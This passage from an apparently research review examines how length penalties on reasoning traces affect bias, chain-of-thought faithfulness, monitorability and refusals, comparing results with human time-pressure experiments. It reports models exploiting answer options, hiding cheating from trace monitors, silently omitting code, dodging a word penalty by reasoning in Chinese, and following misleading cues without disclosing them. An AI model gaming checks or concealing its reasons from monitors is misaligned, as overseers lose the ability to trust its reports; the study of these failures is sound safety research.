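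More reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to use shortcuts. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without letting them see the answer options while they reasoned. Reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options, for instance by working backwards from them or ruling out unlikely ones. A length penalty could discourage such shortcuts if they take many tokens.

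Evidence on how trace length relates to social bias is inconsistent. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer traces in Qwen3 models strongly predicted biased answers. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), longer traces were only slightly less likely to end in a correct answer, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.23. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) proposes that as a trace gets longer, the model becomes more confident in whichever answer it is already drifting towards, which could explain both results. More reasoning would then strengthen an existing bias but help when the reasoning so far is sound. In the drift-diffusion model, the biased case corresponds to drift towards the wrong answer, which a higher threshold can't correct.

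*Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how a model's own values affect its numerical estimates, found the reverse correlation. Claude Opus 4.7 showed less bias in its longer traces on eight of nine questions. The paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias, because the model's first estimate may explain both the longer trace and the lower bias. When that estimate falls on the side the model's values disfavour, the model reasons for longer and ends up with a less biased answer.

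Directly changing the amount of reasoning avoids this problem. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* did so with 30 management decisions covering six well-known human biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. If models were like people in the belief-bias experiment, more reasoning should have reduced the biases, but no model showed a reliable reduction. The best test came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average reasoning rose from zero to 620 tokens with no clear change in the size of its biases.

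Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly went in the same direction as in people. The framing effect, in which the same choice gets different answers when described as a gain or a loss, went in the opposite direction. A list of human biases is therefore a poor guide to what a model will get wrong when its reasoning is cut short. With only five decisions per bias and a limited range of trace lengths, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. Asking models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions, but only by about a tenth, which could be chance.

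### When simple rules beat deliberation

Psychologists have long known that less thinking can give better answers. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues have spent three decades studying simple rules that ignore most of the available information. To judge which of two cities is larger, someone using a rule called take-the-best might first ask whether either is a capital. If exactly one is, they choose that city. If not, they move on to the next most reliable cue. On many problems, such rules match or beat methods that weigh every cue, because badly estimated weights for weak cues can add more error than the cues remove.

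*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Bogdan proves that when someone is unsure enough about how reliable their evidence is, they do best to stop after a limited number of good cues. Under a further condition, the best policy is exactly take-the-best. Longer reasoning should therefore make a model's answers worse on questions where it can't tell which of its arguments are sound.

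To test this, Bogdan gave seven models 45 questions and asked them to reason in about 3, 7 or 15 steps, in as many as they liked, or not at all. Some questions had definite answers, such as 23 × 17. Others came from a pool of open questions, such as which of two patients should get the only ventilator, or whether a fifth fundamental force will be confirmed by 2035. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the open questions by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), with no such drop on the questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable open models, less certain in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

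Because Bogdan assigned the lengths at random, the difficulty of a question for the model can't explain the drop in accuracy. The drop is harder to interpret, because "accuracy" here depends on a judgement about which answers are defensible. Nobody knows yet whether physicists will confirm a fifth force by 2035, and people disagree about the ventilator question. With a longer trace, the model may sometimes have reached a different reasonable answer and lost credit for it.

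Take-the-best also works only because it starts with the most reliable cue. A length penalty rewards a model for stopping early, but the model can learn which cue to check first only if its answers can be graded as right or wrong during training. This is possible for mathematics problems but not for questions like the ventilator case, where brevity seemed to help most.

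## Whether shortened reasoning still shows what drove the answer

Developers also read reasoning traces to find out why a model answered as it did, and some have a second model scan them for signs of cheating or bias. The refactoring task showed one way this can fail. The penalised model left out part of a program and did not mention the omission in its trace.

Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects what the model's answer depends on. Monitorability is how well a reader who sees only the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a user's opinion swayed the answer. A length penalty could reduce both if the model leaves out its reasons along with its intermediate steps.

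### How well people report their own reasons

People often misreport why they chose something, even when nobody hurries them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when the experimenters asked for reasons. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make that choice, much as an onlooker would.

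In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to repeatedly pick the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain their choice, varying how long they had to choose. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. People noticed about 13% of these switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions voiced later. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. People noticed no more switches after looking for five seconds than after two, but somewhat more when they could look as long as they liked.

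Thinking aloud is a closer match to a reasoning trace, because people report their thoughts while they work. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. People who thought aloud took longer than people who worked in silence but were about equally accurate. When experimenters asked people to explain their thoughts, accuracy did change, usually for the better.

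These results suggest that even a model's full-length trace may not show the real cause of its answer, in which case shortening the trace removes less information than it seems to. They also suggest that hurrying a model may make its reported reasons slightly less accurate. And if a model can reach the same answer without reporting every influence on it, a length penalty could lead it to leave out influences that still affect the answer.

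All three predictions are weak. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model writes its trace before the answer, and the trace can change the answer. Johansson and colleagues measured whether people noticed a switch, not whether hurried choices get worse explanations. None of these experiments penalized people for each word they used.

### Predicting a model's answers from its trace

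Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test on models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, separately with three of the penalties described earlier: a hard cutoff, an exact target stated in the prompt, and a score that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. They then ran each exact-target model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gives 15 settings from only nine trained models.

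Nobody can directly observe what an answer depends on, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well the trace predicts the model's behaviour. Another language model, the predictor, sees a question and the answer the trained model gave. It then guesses what the trained model will answer to a similar question, once without seeing the trace and once with it. If a_no and a_trace are the shares of correct guesses without and with the trace,

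faithfulness = (a_trace − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

The result is the share of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy that the trace provides. For the original Qwen3-8B, the trace raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 9.5 of a possible 31.7 points, or 30%.

Six of the seven tasks involve predicting something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will quit. The seventh involves choosing which group of people a self-driving car should spare. The next table shows the faithfulness scores for all seven.

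| Model | Before training | Hard cutoff | Shorter than other attempts | Target of 512 | Target of 1,000 | Target of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell reliably in 11 of the 15 settings. The size of the drop was only weakly related to how much the model wrote. Qwen3-8B scored highest with traces of around 350 tokens, 65% shorter than the originals. Olmo3-7B with a 3,000-token target wrote nearly three times as much, and its faithfulness fell by 18 points. The hard cutoff reduced faithfulness the least, possibly because it doesn't penalize traces already within the limit.

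The exact-target columns are especially informative because the three targets in each row use the same trained weights. If short traces had caused the loss of faithfulness, a longer target should have restored some of it. Faithfulness recovered slightly for Qwen3-4B, but the other two models scored lowest at the longest target. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from how training changed the model.

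#### Less consistent answers

Training made most of the models more likely to give different answers to the same question on different attempts, which limits how well anyone can predict them. If a model answers A on 60% of attempts, even the best possible predictor will be right only 60% of the time, however good the trace is.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this ceiling by sampling ten answers to each question and always guessing the most common one. Qwen3-4B originally scored 32.7% against a ceiling of 64.0%, so its traces provided about half of what was possible. After training with the penalty that compares attempts, the ceiling fell by 14.8 points. If the traces had still provided the same fraction, the lower ceiling alone would have reduced the score by about 7.6 points, which is 80% of the actual drop. Lower consistency explained more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings.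 Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

The drift-diffusion model predicts that answers become somewhat less consistent under pressure. A solver with a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 1 gives the same answer on two attempts at a problem 79% of the time, and halving the threshold lowers this to 61%. The model also predicts that raising the threshold restores consistency, but all three language models answered slightly less consistently with the 3,000-token target than with the 512-token one. A lower threshold therefore can't be the whole explanation.

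One of the seven tasks, which asks whether a woman of Pima heritage has diabetes given facts such as her age, weight and glucose level, illustrates the loss. The original Olmo3-7B in effect decided by glucose level. It answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After exact-target training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes on 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

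The trained model's traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. A reader would learn which factor the model treated as most important but would be wrong to expect the answer to follow from it. Whether this counts as unfaithful depends partly on the definition, because a trace can describe one attempt accurately and still predict the next one poorly. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model has the same problem either way.

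Training improved consistency on some tasks. When Qwen3-4B predicted how bank customers would respond to marketing, its consistency rose from 74.7% to between 83% and 85% after exact-target training, and its faithfulness score rose by about 20 points. So length penalties don't make models inconsistent in general, and an average over tasks hides large changes in both directions.

#### The cases that tip the answer

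Readers most need a trace when a small change in the question changes the answer, because they want to know what mattered. Traces were worst in these cases even before training. When predictors saw the original models' traces, they were 2 to 3 points less accurate on pairs of questions where the answer changed.

In one pair, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second. In its trace for the first patient, it dismissed genetic risk and settled on glucose as the main factor. All three predictors that read this trace expected a no for the second patient, which was wrong, while all three that hadn't read it expected a yes. Like the shoppers, the model gave a sensible reason but didn't identify the factor that made the difference.

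Length training made this worse in 10 of the 15 settings, where the trace lowered the predictors' accuracy on these pairs by a further 3 to 8 points. So the traces themselves did lose some information, but mainly about the changes that altered the answer.

### Detecting an outside influence

A reader often needs to know whether one particular thing, such as a user's opinion, swayed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether the trace shows this. They added a cue favouring one answer to the prompt, then asked a monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge from the trace alone whether the cue had influenced the model.

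They scored the monitor with a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). No one can tell which individual answers the cue caused, because the model sometimes gives the same answer without it. The measure therefore estimates the smallest share of these answers that the cue must have caused:

R = [P(cued answer with cue) − P(cued answer without cue)] / P(cued answer with cue)

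A monitor should flag at least this share. If F is the share of cued answers that it flags when the cue is present, and N₀ and N₁ are the shares of cases it correctly leaves unflagged without and with the cue, then

monitorability = min(1, F / R) × √(N₀ · N₁)

Suppose a model picks the cued answer 50% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, so R is 0.6. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers gets 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 on the first factor. If it correctly leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged in both conditions, the final score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags every case or no cases scores zero.

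#### Users' opinions

The first kind of cue tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model helps a user with a question, such as whether tax credits for clean energy are good policy, and the prompt reveals the user's leanings. Some prompts state them, while in others the model has to infer them from emails, chat messages or browsing history.

Shorter traces still showed this influence. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even though some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces typically summarised the user's profile first, then related the answer to it. The trained models' answers also shifted toward users' opinions about as often as before, and any clear change in this effect was a decrease.

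#### Misleading medical cues

The other cues were sentences added to 150 medical exam questions. Each described a wrong option as either what most colleagues believed or what doctors most frequently diagnosed. Monitorability usually fell by 0.1 or less, except with the 512-token target, which lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Token count alone doesn't explain these drops. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B after hard-cutoff training, but Olmo3-7B's monitorability was 0.49 and Qwen3-8B's was 0.83. The reduction in length from the same model's original traces was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68. Olmo3-7B's original traces may have been long partly because it needed more words before it mentioned the cue.

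Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the cue's influence disappeared from traces in two ways. In one, the trace no longer mentioned the cue. For example, one question describes a 15-year-old who develops muscle rigidity and a high fever after surgery. The right treatment is dantrolene, but the cue favoured cyproheptadine. The original Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and gave the cue as its reason. The trained model with the 512-token target also chose cyproheptadine but gave only a clinical argument. The monitor judged that the trace ignored the cue in 40% of the trained model's cued answers, up from 6%.

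At other times the trace still mentioned the cue, but as support for a conclusion the model had apparently reached by itself. One trace from Qwen3-4B included the statement that "colleagues correctly identify" the cued option. Such cases rose from 11% to 37% of Qwen3-4B's cued answers, and a monitor can easily miss them because nothing in the trace looks like deference.

The difference between the two kinds of cue is plausible given how people explain their own choices. A user's profile is part of the information the model works from, so the model mentions it in the ordinary course of answering. A remark about colleagues has no place in a proper diagnosis, and the model can always give a respectable clinical argument instead. People in the stockings experiment had the same choice between the real cause and a better-sounding one. The comparison is loose, though, since the tasks also differ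 in subject and format.

The medical cues also swayed some models more after training. With the penalty that compares attempts, the remark about frequent diagnoses raised Olmo3-7B's chance of choosing the wrong option by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. On Qwen3-4B with the 512-token target, the remark about colleagues raised it by 31 points instead of 21. The heaviest compression could make a model follow a misleading cue more often and reveal it less often.

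These scores come from one monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that such tests measure the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable monitor may extract more from the same text. Such a monitor might recover some of the loss when a trace obscures the cue, but probably little when the trace omits it.

### Two ways to count a hint

Two other experiments led to opposite conclusions about length penalties, though they tested some of the same models. Both used a hint test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. If the model switches to D, the researchers check whether its trace mentions the hint. Anthropic ran a well-known version in 2025, without a length penalty, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time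 on average. Some of those hints were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Arora and Zanette ran the test on 5,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter model. Before length training, 62% of the switched answers had a trace that named the hint. The share fell to 58% under the lightest penalty and to between 48% and 52% under the three heavier ones. They conclude that compression generally makes a model less faithful, though the share stayed well above the 30% for a comparable model without reasoning training. They didn't report results for a model given the same mathematics training without a penalty, so some of the drop may come from that training.

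In the study that used the spelling check and the refactoring task, faithfulness rose with the penalty, both in two models the researchers trained themselves and in Arora and Zanette's models.

The studies disagree because they define acknowledging the hint differently. Arora and Zanette searched each trace for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later study used a language model to judge whether the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that mentions the professor's view, includes a plan to think independently, and then ends with the professor's answer passes the word search but fails the stricter test.

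| Per 100 switched answers | Never names the hint | Names it but dismisses it | Gives it as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 38 | 42 | 20 |
| After the penalty | 48 | 22 | 30 |

Mentions fall from 62% to 52%, while stated dependence rises from 20% to 30%. When the two researchers counted mentions instead, they reproduced the earlier result within its margin of error for all but one model. They also found that moving the hint elsewhere in the prompt changed the rates considerably, so neither set of percentages is a fixed property of a model.

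Stated dependence on a hint is a better measure of faithfulness than mention of the hint. If a model dismisses a hint and then follows it, its trace misrepresents how the model reached the answer. A mention is still useful for monitoring because it alerts the reader to the hint.

It is unclear why dependence rose. In the original models, shorter traces tended to be more faithful, so the penalty might have raised dependence just by shortening the traces. To check, the researchers calculated how faithful the original Qwen3-4B would have been if its traces had been the same lengths as the penalised model's. The difference in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained. At any given length, the penalised model was more faithful than the original.

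The researchers also showed each model a trace and asked whether the hint had been a significant input, then asked the reverse question to cancel out any bias towards answering yes. The penalised model more often reported using the hint than the original model did, even when both read the same trace. These after-the-fact reports could be wrong for the same reasons as the shoppers', but they count against the idea that the penalty had taught the model to conceal its reasons.

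Both versions of the test have a further problem if length training makes answers less consistent. Suppose a model changes its answer on 12% of questions when it tries again, and its new answers spread evenly over the three other options. It will switch to the hinted option on 4% of questions by chance. If the hint causes another 16%, a fifth of all switches to the hinted option have nothing to do with the hint, and traces for those switches are correct not to credit it. More inconsistency would therefore make a model look less faithful even if its traces were as faithful as before. The measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* corrects for this by subtracting the cued answers a model gives without the cue.

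The increase in faithfulness may also stop at shorter lengths. In the later study, faithfulness was highest at intermediate trace lengths, and the researchers couldn't shorten the output below about 15% of its original length without damaging the model's abilities. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that medical cues became much harder to detect only under the heaviest compression. The studies agree more than their headline findings suggest, since both are consistent with extreme shortening hiding an influence that moderate shortening needn't hide.

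### Other length penalties

Two other studies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise also have conflicting results. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under pressure*, penalised the number of words in the trace and found no consistent effect on monitorability. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted that a length penalty would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks with a penalty that applied above a fixed length.

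Some of MacDermott and colleagues' models avoided the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter probably counted a whole sentence as one word. Those traces had low word counts but contained as much reasoning as before. A monitor that reads Chinese could easily follow them, but the case shows that a penalty can push a model towards text that is harder for some readers to follow.

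*Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties and larger models' lower reliance on written reasoning among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. In its experiments on models from OpenAI and other companies at different effort settings, longer traces were generally easier to monitor. The paper suggests that a developer could replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at high effort, which can be as accurate and easier to monitor but requires more computation.

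That finding is hard to reconcile with the small effect of length in most of the sycophancy and medical tests. But a model trained to be brief may learn which sentences it can leave out, while a model run at low effort may just write less of everything.

### Penalising what the trace contains

A length penalty deducts the same amount for a sentence saying the model took a shortcut as for any other sentence of the same length. Suppose that sentence is 20 tokens long and the penalty is one point per 100,000 tokens. Leaving it out gains the model 0.0002 points, the same as cutting 20 tokens of repeated arithmetic. If a grader instead deducts half a point whenever a trace mentions a shortcut, leaving the sentence out gains 2,500 times as much, and cutting the arithmetic gains nothing.

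Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) deliberately applied this kind of pressure in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, they penalised a model for traces that revealed it was cheating on its tasks, and the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. Anyone who judged the model by its traces alone would have underestimated how much it cheated.

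Nothing this severe has appeared under a pure length penalty, but the experiments so far were unlikely to produce it. Arora and Zanette, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, and the side-effects study all trained their models on mathematics problems, which contain no hints, users' opinions or opportunities to cheat. Training therefore never directly rewarded a model for omitting an influence from its reasoning, and any change in the hint and cue tests had to come from a general tendency toward brevity.

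Length penalties could have a different effect in training on tasks where cheating is possible. A model that debates whether to cheat writes more than one that cheats without comment, and both get the same reward for the answer. A length penalty would therefore favour cheating without comment, even if the content of the reasoning isn't penalised. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test long tasks with hidden objectives, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete them reliably enough to evaluate.

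### Answers that need no written reasoning

A trace has to contain the step that decided the answer only if the model can't take that step without writing it out. Models can answer many questions without written reasoning. Qwen3-14B got half of the MMLU-Pro questions right with no reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well without its trace on most of Vankov and colleagues' tasks. On such questions, the answer may be settled before the trace begins, and the trace can be anything from an accurate record of what drove the answer to a plausible but inaccurate one.

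Following a hint or a colleague's opinion takes even less computation than answering a question, so a model never needs to write about it. This is why hint tests can find unfaithful traces at any length. They also provide little evidence about harder cases. A model that has to do a long calculation to cheat would probably have to write some of it down, and a length penalty can't remove steps the model needs without lowering its success rate.

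Long traces contain much that the answer doesn't need. Khullar and Panda, in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* (2025), found that backtracking can help models reach the right answer, but that their traces don't faithfully show the minimum computation a task requires. Arora and Zanette's heaviest penalty cut the average number of backtracks on MATH problems from 19 to 6 and the number of checks from 4.6 to 1.2. Some of the removed steps were surplus, but the model's accuracy on those problems also fell, so others were probably useful.

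The more reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the less a reader can conclude from a trace that doesn't mention a cause. Suppose a cue drives one answer in five, and the trace mentions it in 90% of those cases. If a trace doesn't mention the cue, there is still about a 2% chance that the cue drove the answer. If traces mention the cue in only 60% of those cases, the chance rises to about 9%. If they never mention it, the chance is 20%, the same as before reading the trace.

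A researcher can estimate how far this applies to a task by having the model answer with its reasoning switched off. If accuracy barely changes, the model didn't need to write down what its answer depended on, so a short, tidy trace is weak evidence of what caused the answer. If accuracy drops sharply, as it did when models had to count letters without writing, the written reasoning contains at least part of what determined the answer.

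## Refusals, honesty and rule-following with less deliberation

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and follow rules. A penalty on reasoning length could weaken this behavior if it depends on deliberation. But if a model behaves well by default and long reasoning mostly produces excuses not to, the penalty could improve its behavior. Psychologists have debated the same two possibilities in people, and have tested them by giving people very little time to decide whether to share money or lie to get it.

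### Sharing money in ten seconds

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies with economic games and found that people who decided faster cooperated more. In one game, four people each receive $4 and choose how much to put into a common project. The project doubles the money and splits it evenly among the four, so each dollar returns 50 cents to the person who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, they all double their money, but whatever the others do, each person earns more by contributing nothing.

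In one of the experiments, some people had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. The hurried people contributed 15 percentage points more of their money. But about half the participants missed the time limit, and the analysis left them out.

Excluding people who miss the time limit can create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and contribute 80% of their money, the other half decide slowly and contribute 50%, and time pressure changes nobody's contribution. If the researchers exclude everyone who misses the limit, only the quick deciders remain in the hurried group, which averages 80%. Everyone in the other group can obey the instruction to wait, so that group keeps both kinds of people and averages 65%. The hurried group then appears 15 percentage points more generous.

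Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, using a method and analysis fixed in advance. In the hurried group, 65.9% took longer than the time limit. Hurried people contributed 0.37 points less than the others (95% interval −2.60 to 1.86) when the researchers included everyone, but 10.37 points more when they excluded those who disobeyed the instructions.

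Selection probably explains most of that gap. If time pressure raised contributions by 10.37 points among the 34.1% who met the limit and had no effect on the rest, the average over everyone would rise by about 3.5 points, well above the top of the interval. A smaller effect is still possible, because an average rise of 1.86 points over everyone could reflect a rise of about 5.5 points among those who met the limit.

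The dispute continued after the replication. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) used a design that got more people to obey the time limits, and it reports the first independent evidence that time pressure increases cooperation. It also notes that none of the 12 earlier studies by unaffiliated groups had found this effect.

*Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) points out that people in the earlier experiments could read the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. The study used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people do best together by cooperating but each does better individually by being selfish. When the researchers put the time limit on the instruction screen itself, cooperation fell.

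Rand and colleagues theorized that people develop a cooperative habit if they usually benefit from cooperation in daily life, and a selfish one if they don't. Hurried people should then follow whichever habit they have, so not everyone's first impulse would be generous. Bouwmeester and colleagues looked for evidence of this by asking people how much they trusted others, but the effect of time pressure didn't reliably depend on trust.

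### Lying under a time limit

In experiments on honesty, people often roll a die under a paper cup with a small hole that only they can look through. Their pay depends on the number they report. Nobody can identify an individual liar, but honest reports should average about 3.5 across a group.

*Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012) found more lying under time pressure. In the first experiment, people rolled a die three times and had to report the first roll. Reports averaged 4.56 with a 20-second limit and 3.87 without one. In the second, people rolled only once, and reports averaged 4.38 with an eight-second limit and 3.42 without one.

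Shalvi and colleagues conclude that people lie automatically and hold back only when they have time to think and no excuse. Seeing a higher number on a later roll provides an excuse, which would explain why even unhurried people lied in the first experiment. People probably didn't report high numbers because they forgot the real one, since 25 of 26 other students reported correctly when the researchers paid them to do so under the same time limits.

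Each experiment's analysis included only 72 people, though. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020) reports two direct replications of the single-roll experiment, with 428 and 297 people, and time pressure didn't increase cheating in either. In the first replication, the data were 16 times more probable if time pressure had no effect than if it had one. In the second, they were almost 10 times more probable.

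Other experiments found the opposite effect. Capraro (2017), in *Does the truth come naturally?*, gave 1,013 people private information and a financial reason to misreport it. People who had to report it within 5 seconds were more honest than people who had to wait 30 seconds.

The private information was the number of the person's group, which was on the screen when they answered. Hurried people might therefore have typed the number in front of them without thinking about honesty. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, tested this by showing half of their 1,389 participants the other group's number. For them, telling the truth meant typing a number that wasn't on the screen. An honest report earned both players 10 cents, while a lie earned the liar 15 cents and the other player 5.

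| Number on the screen | Honest under time pressure | Honest after a forced wait |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 65.5% | 56.8% |
| Other group | 72.5% | 69.7% |

When people saw the other group's number, those under time pressure were slightly more honest, though the difference could be chance. If hurried people simply copied the number they saw, they should have been less honest. The experiment also compared fairly slow decisions with very slow ones. The hurried people took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 41.4 for the others, and only 8.4% of the hurried people answered within 5 seconds.

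One proposed way to reconcile these results is to distinguish lies by who loses from them. In the dice experiments, the money comes from the experimenter's budget, whereas in Capraro's game it comes from another player. People's automatic response might be to lie when the victim is abstract and to tell the truth when the victim is a particular person.

*Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 764 people in China with an online version of the dice task. Because the dice were virtual, the researchers knew who had lied. Under time pressure 27% cheated, compared with 25% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People cheated more when another participant would lose money (30%) than when none would (22%), the reverse of earlier findings. Time pressure had no clear effect in either case.

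Time may matter more for noticing a chance to lie than for deciding whether to take it. Konrad, Lohse and Simon (2017) found that more time did not affect people's conscious decision to misreport. All participants in Capraro, Schulz and Rand's experiment had answered questions about which report paid the most, so they already knew lying was profitable.

Hurrying people can also push them towards the answer others want to hear. Pinker's *Time Pressure Can Squeeze the Truth* describes an experiment by John Protzko and colleagues in which people were more likely to lie about themselves when they had to answer quickly. Two further experiments by Protzko's team and three by independent laboratories replicated the result. People are well practised at describing themselves flatteringly, which may be why this effect has been more reliable than the effect of time pressure on lying for money.

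### Doctors in a hurry

Medical diagnosis is closer to what people use reasoning models for, and the evidence there is also mixed. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment that ALQahtani and colleagues published in 2016. They gave written cases to 42 doctors and made half of them believe they were falling behind schedule. Those doctors answered faster and less accurately.

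Norman and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy in 2014, when they told some junior doctors to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The review also describes two studies that didn't find it, one of which gave cases to 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors and asked some of them to imagine working fast in an emergency department. The type of pressure may explain part of the disagreement, because a doctor who believes they are failing to keep up has more to worry about than one who has only been told to be quick.

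A more recent experiment, *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, found that emergency physicians under time pressure spent less time listing possible diagnoses, but found no reliable change in how often they included the intended diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung. The analysis covered only 39 physicians, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

Time pressure was clearly harmful when people had to look something up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 clinical questions from memory with no time limit, then answered them again using a medical literature search system under varying time pressure.

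| Time pressure during the search | Correct from memory | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% |

People answering from memory did about as well as guessing among the three possible answers, so they had no good first answer to give when rushed. An experienced doctor who recognises a disease at once can lose much less accuracy by hurrying.

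### What this predicts for models

In the human experiments, pressure seems to make people rely on their dominant response, the one that comes to mind first. The experiments don't support a general prediction that less thinking makes conduct better or worse. The evidence that people fall back on their dominant response is much stronger in conflict tasks, such as the one with the arrows, than in moral decisions, where most of the large experiments found little or no effect. That could mean people's first and considered responses are about equally honest and generous on average.

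As with shortcuts, the effect of length pressure on a model's conduct should depend on how its quick responses differ from its considered ones. Let q be the share of responses that are quick, and let g_quick and g_slow be the shares of quick and considered responses that are appropriate. If pressure raises q by Δq, then

change in appropriate responses = Δq · (g_quick − g_slow)

The next table uses invented figures to show what happens when length pressure raises the share of quick responses from 10% to 30%.

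| Request | Quick responses that are right | Considered responses that are right | Change under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
| Harmful, but disguised as harmless | 40% | 90% | −10 points |
| Harmless, but sounds dangerous | 60% | 95% | −7 points |
| Harmful, with a tempting excuse to comply | 90% | 70% | +4 points |

A safety test with only openly harmful requests would therefore show no change, even if the model had become worse at handling disguised ones. The overall refusal rate could also stay the same while the model refused more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones.

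### Refusals after length training

The two researchers who ran the spelling check and the refactoring task also tested refusals. They gave about 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception to versions of three models trained with and without the length penalty. Another language model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal.

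Terse refusals became more common in all three models, rising by about 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 3 in an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model, according to the researchers' rough statistics. Refusals with an explanation became less common. The two kinds of compliance changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model.

The researchers predicted that terse refusals would become more common, because they are the shortest way to refuse. They also expected more full compliance, since a model can save tokens by leaving out warnings, but full compliance didn't consistently increase. The penalty seems to have changed how the models refused much more than whether they refused.

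This fits the prediction for openly harmful requests, where quick and considered responses should usually agree. The shorter refusals are also a fairly direct result of training, because the penalty counted tokens in the answer as well as the trace. They still make the model less useful, because someone with a legitimate question about fraud learns nothing from a bare refusal, while an explanation may help them ask a question the model can answer.

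Earlier results suggest that worse effects may appear when requests contain misleading cues. Under heavy length penalties, some of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' models followed misleading medical cues more often. A disguised harmful request also contains a cue that favours the wrong response, such as a claim that the user is a security researcher. A useful test would give the same models disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, both before and after length training.

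### Reasoning over written safety rules

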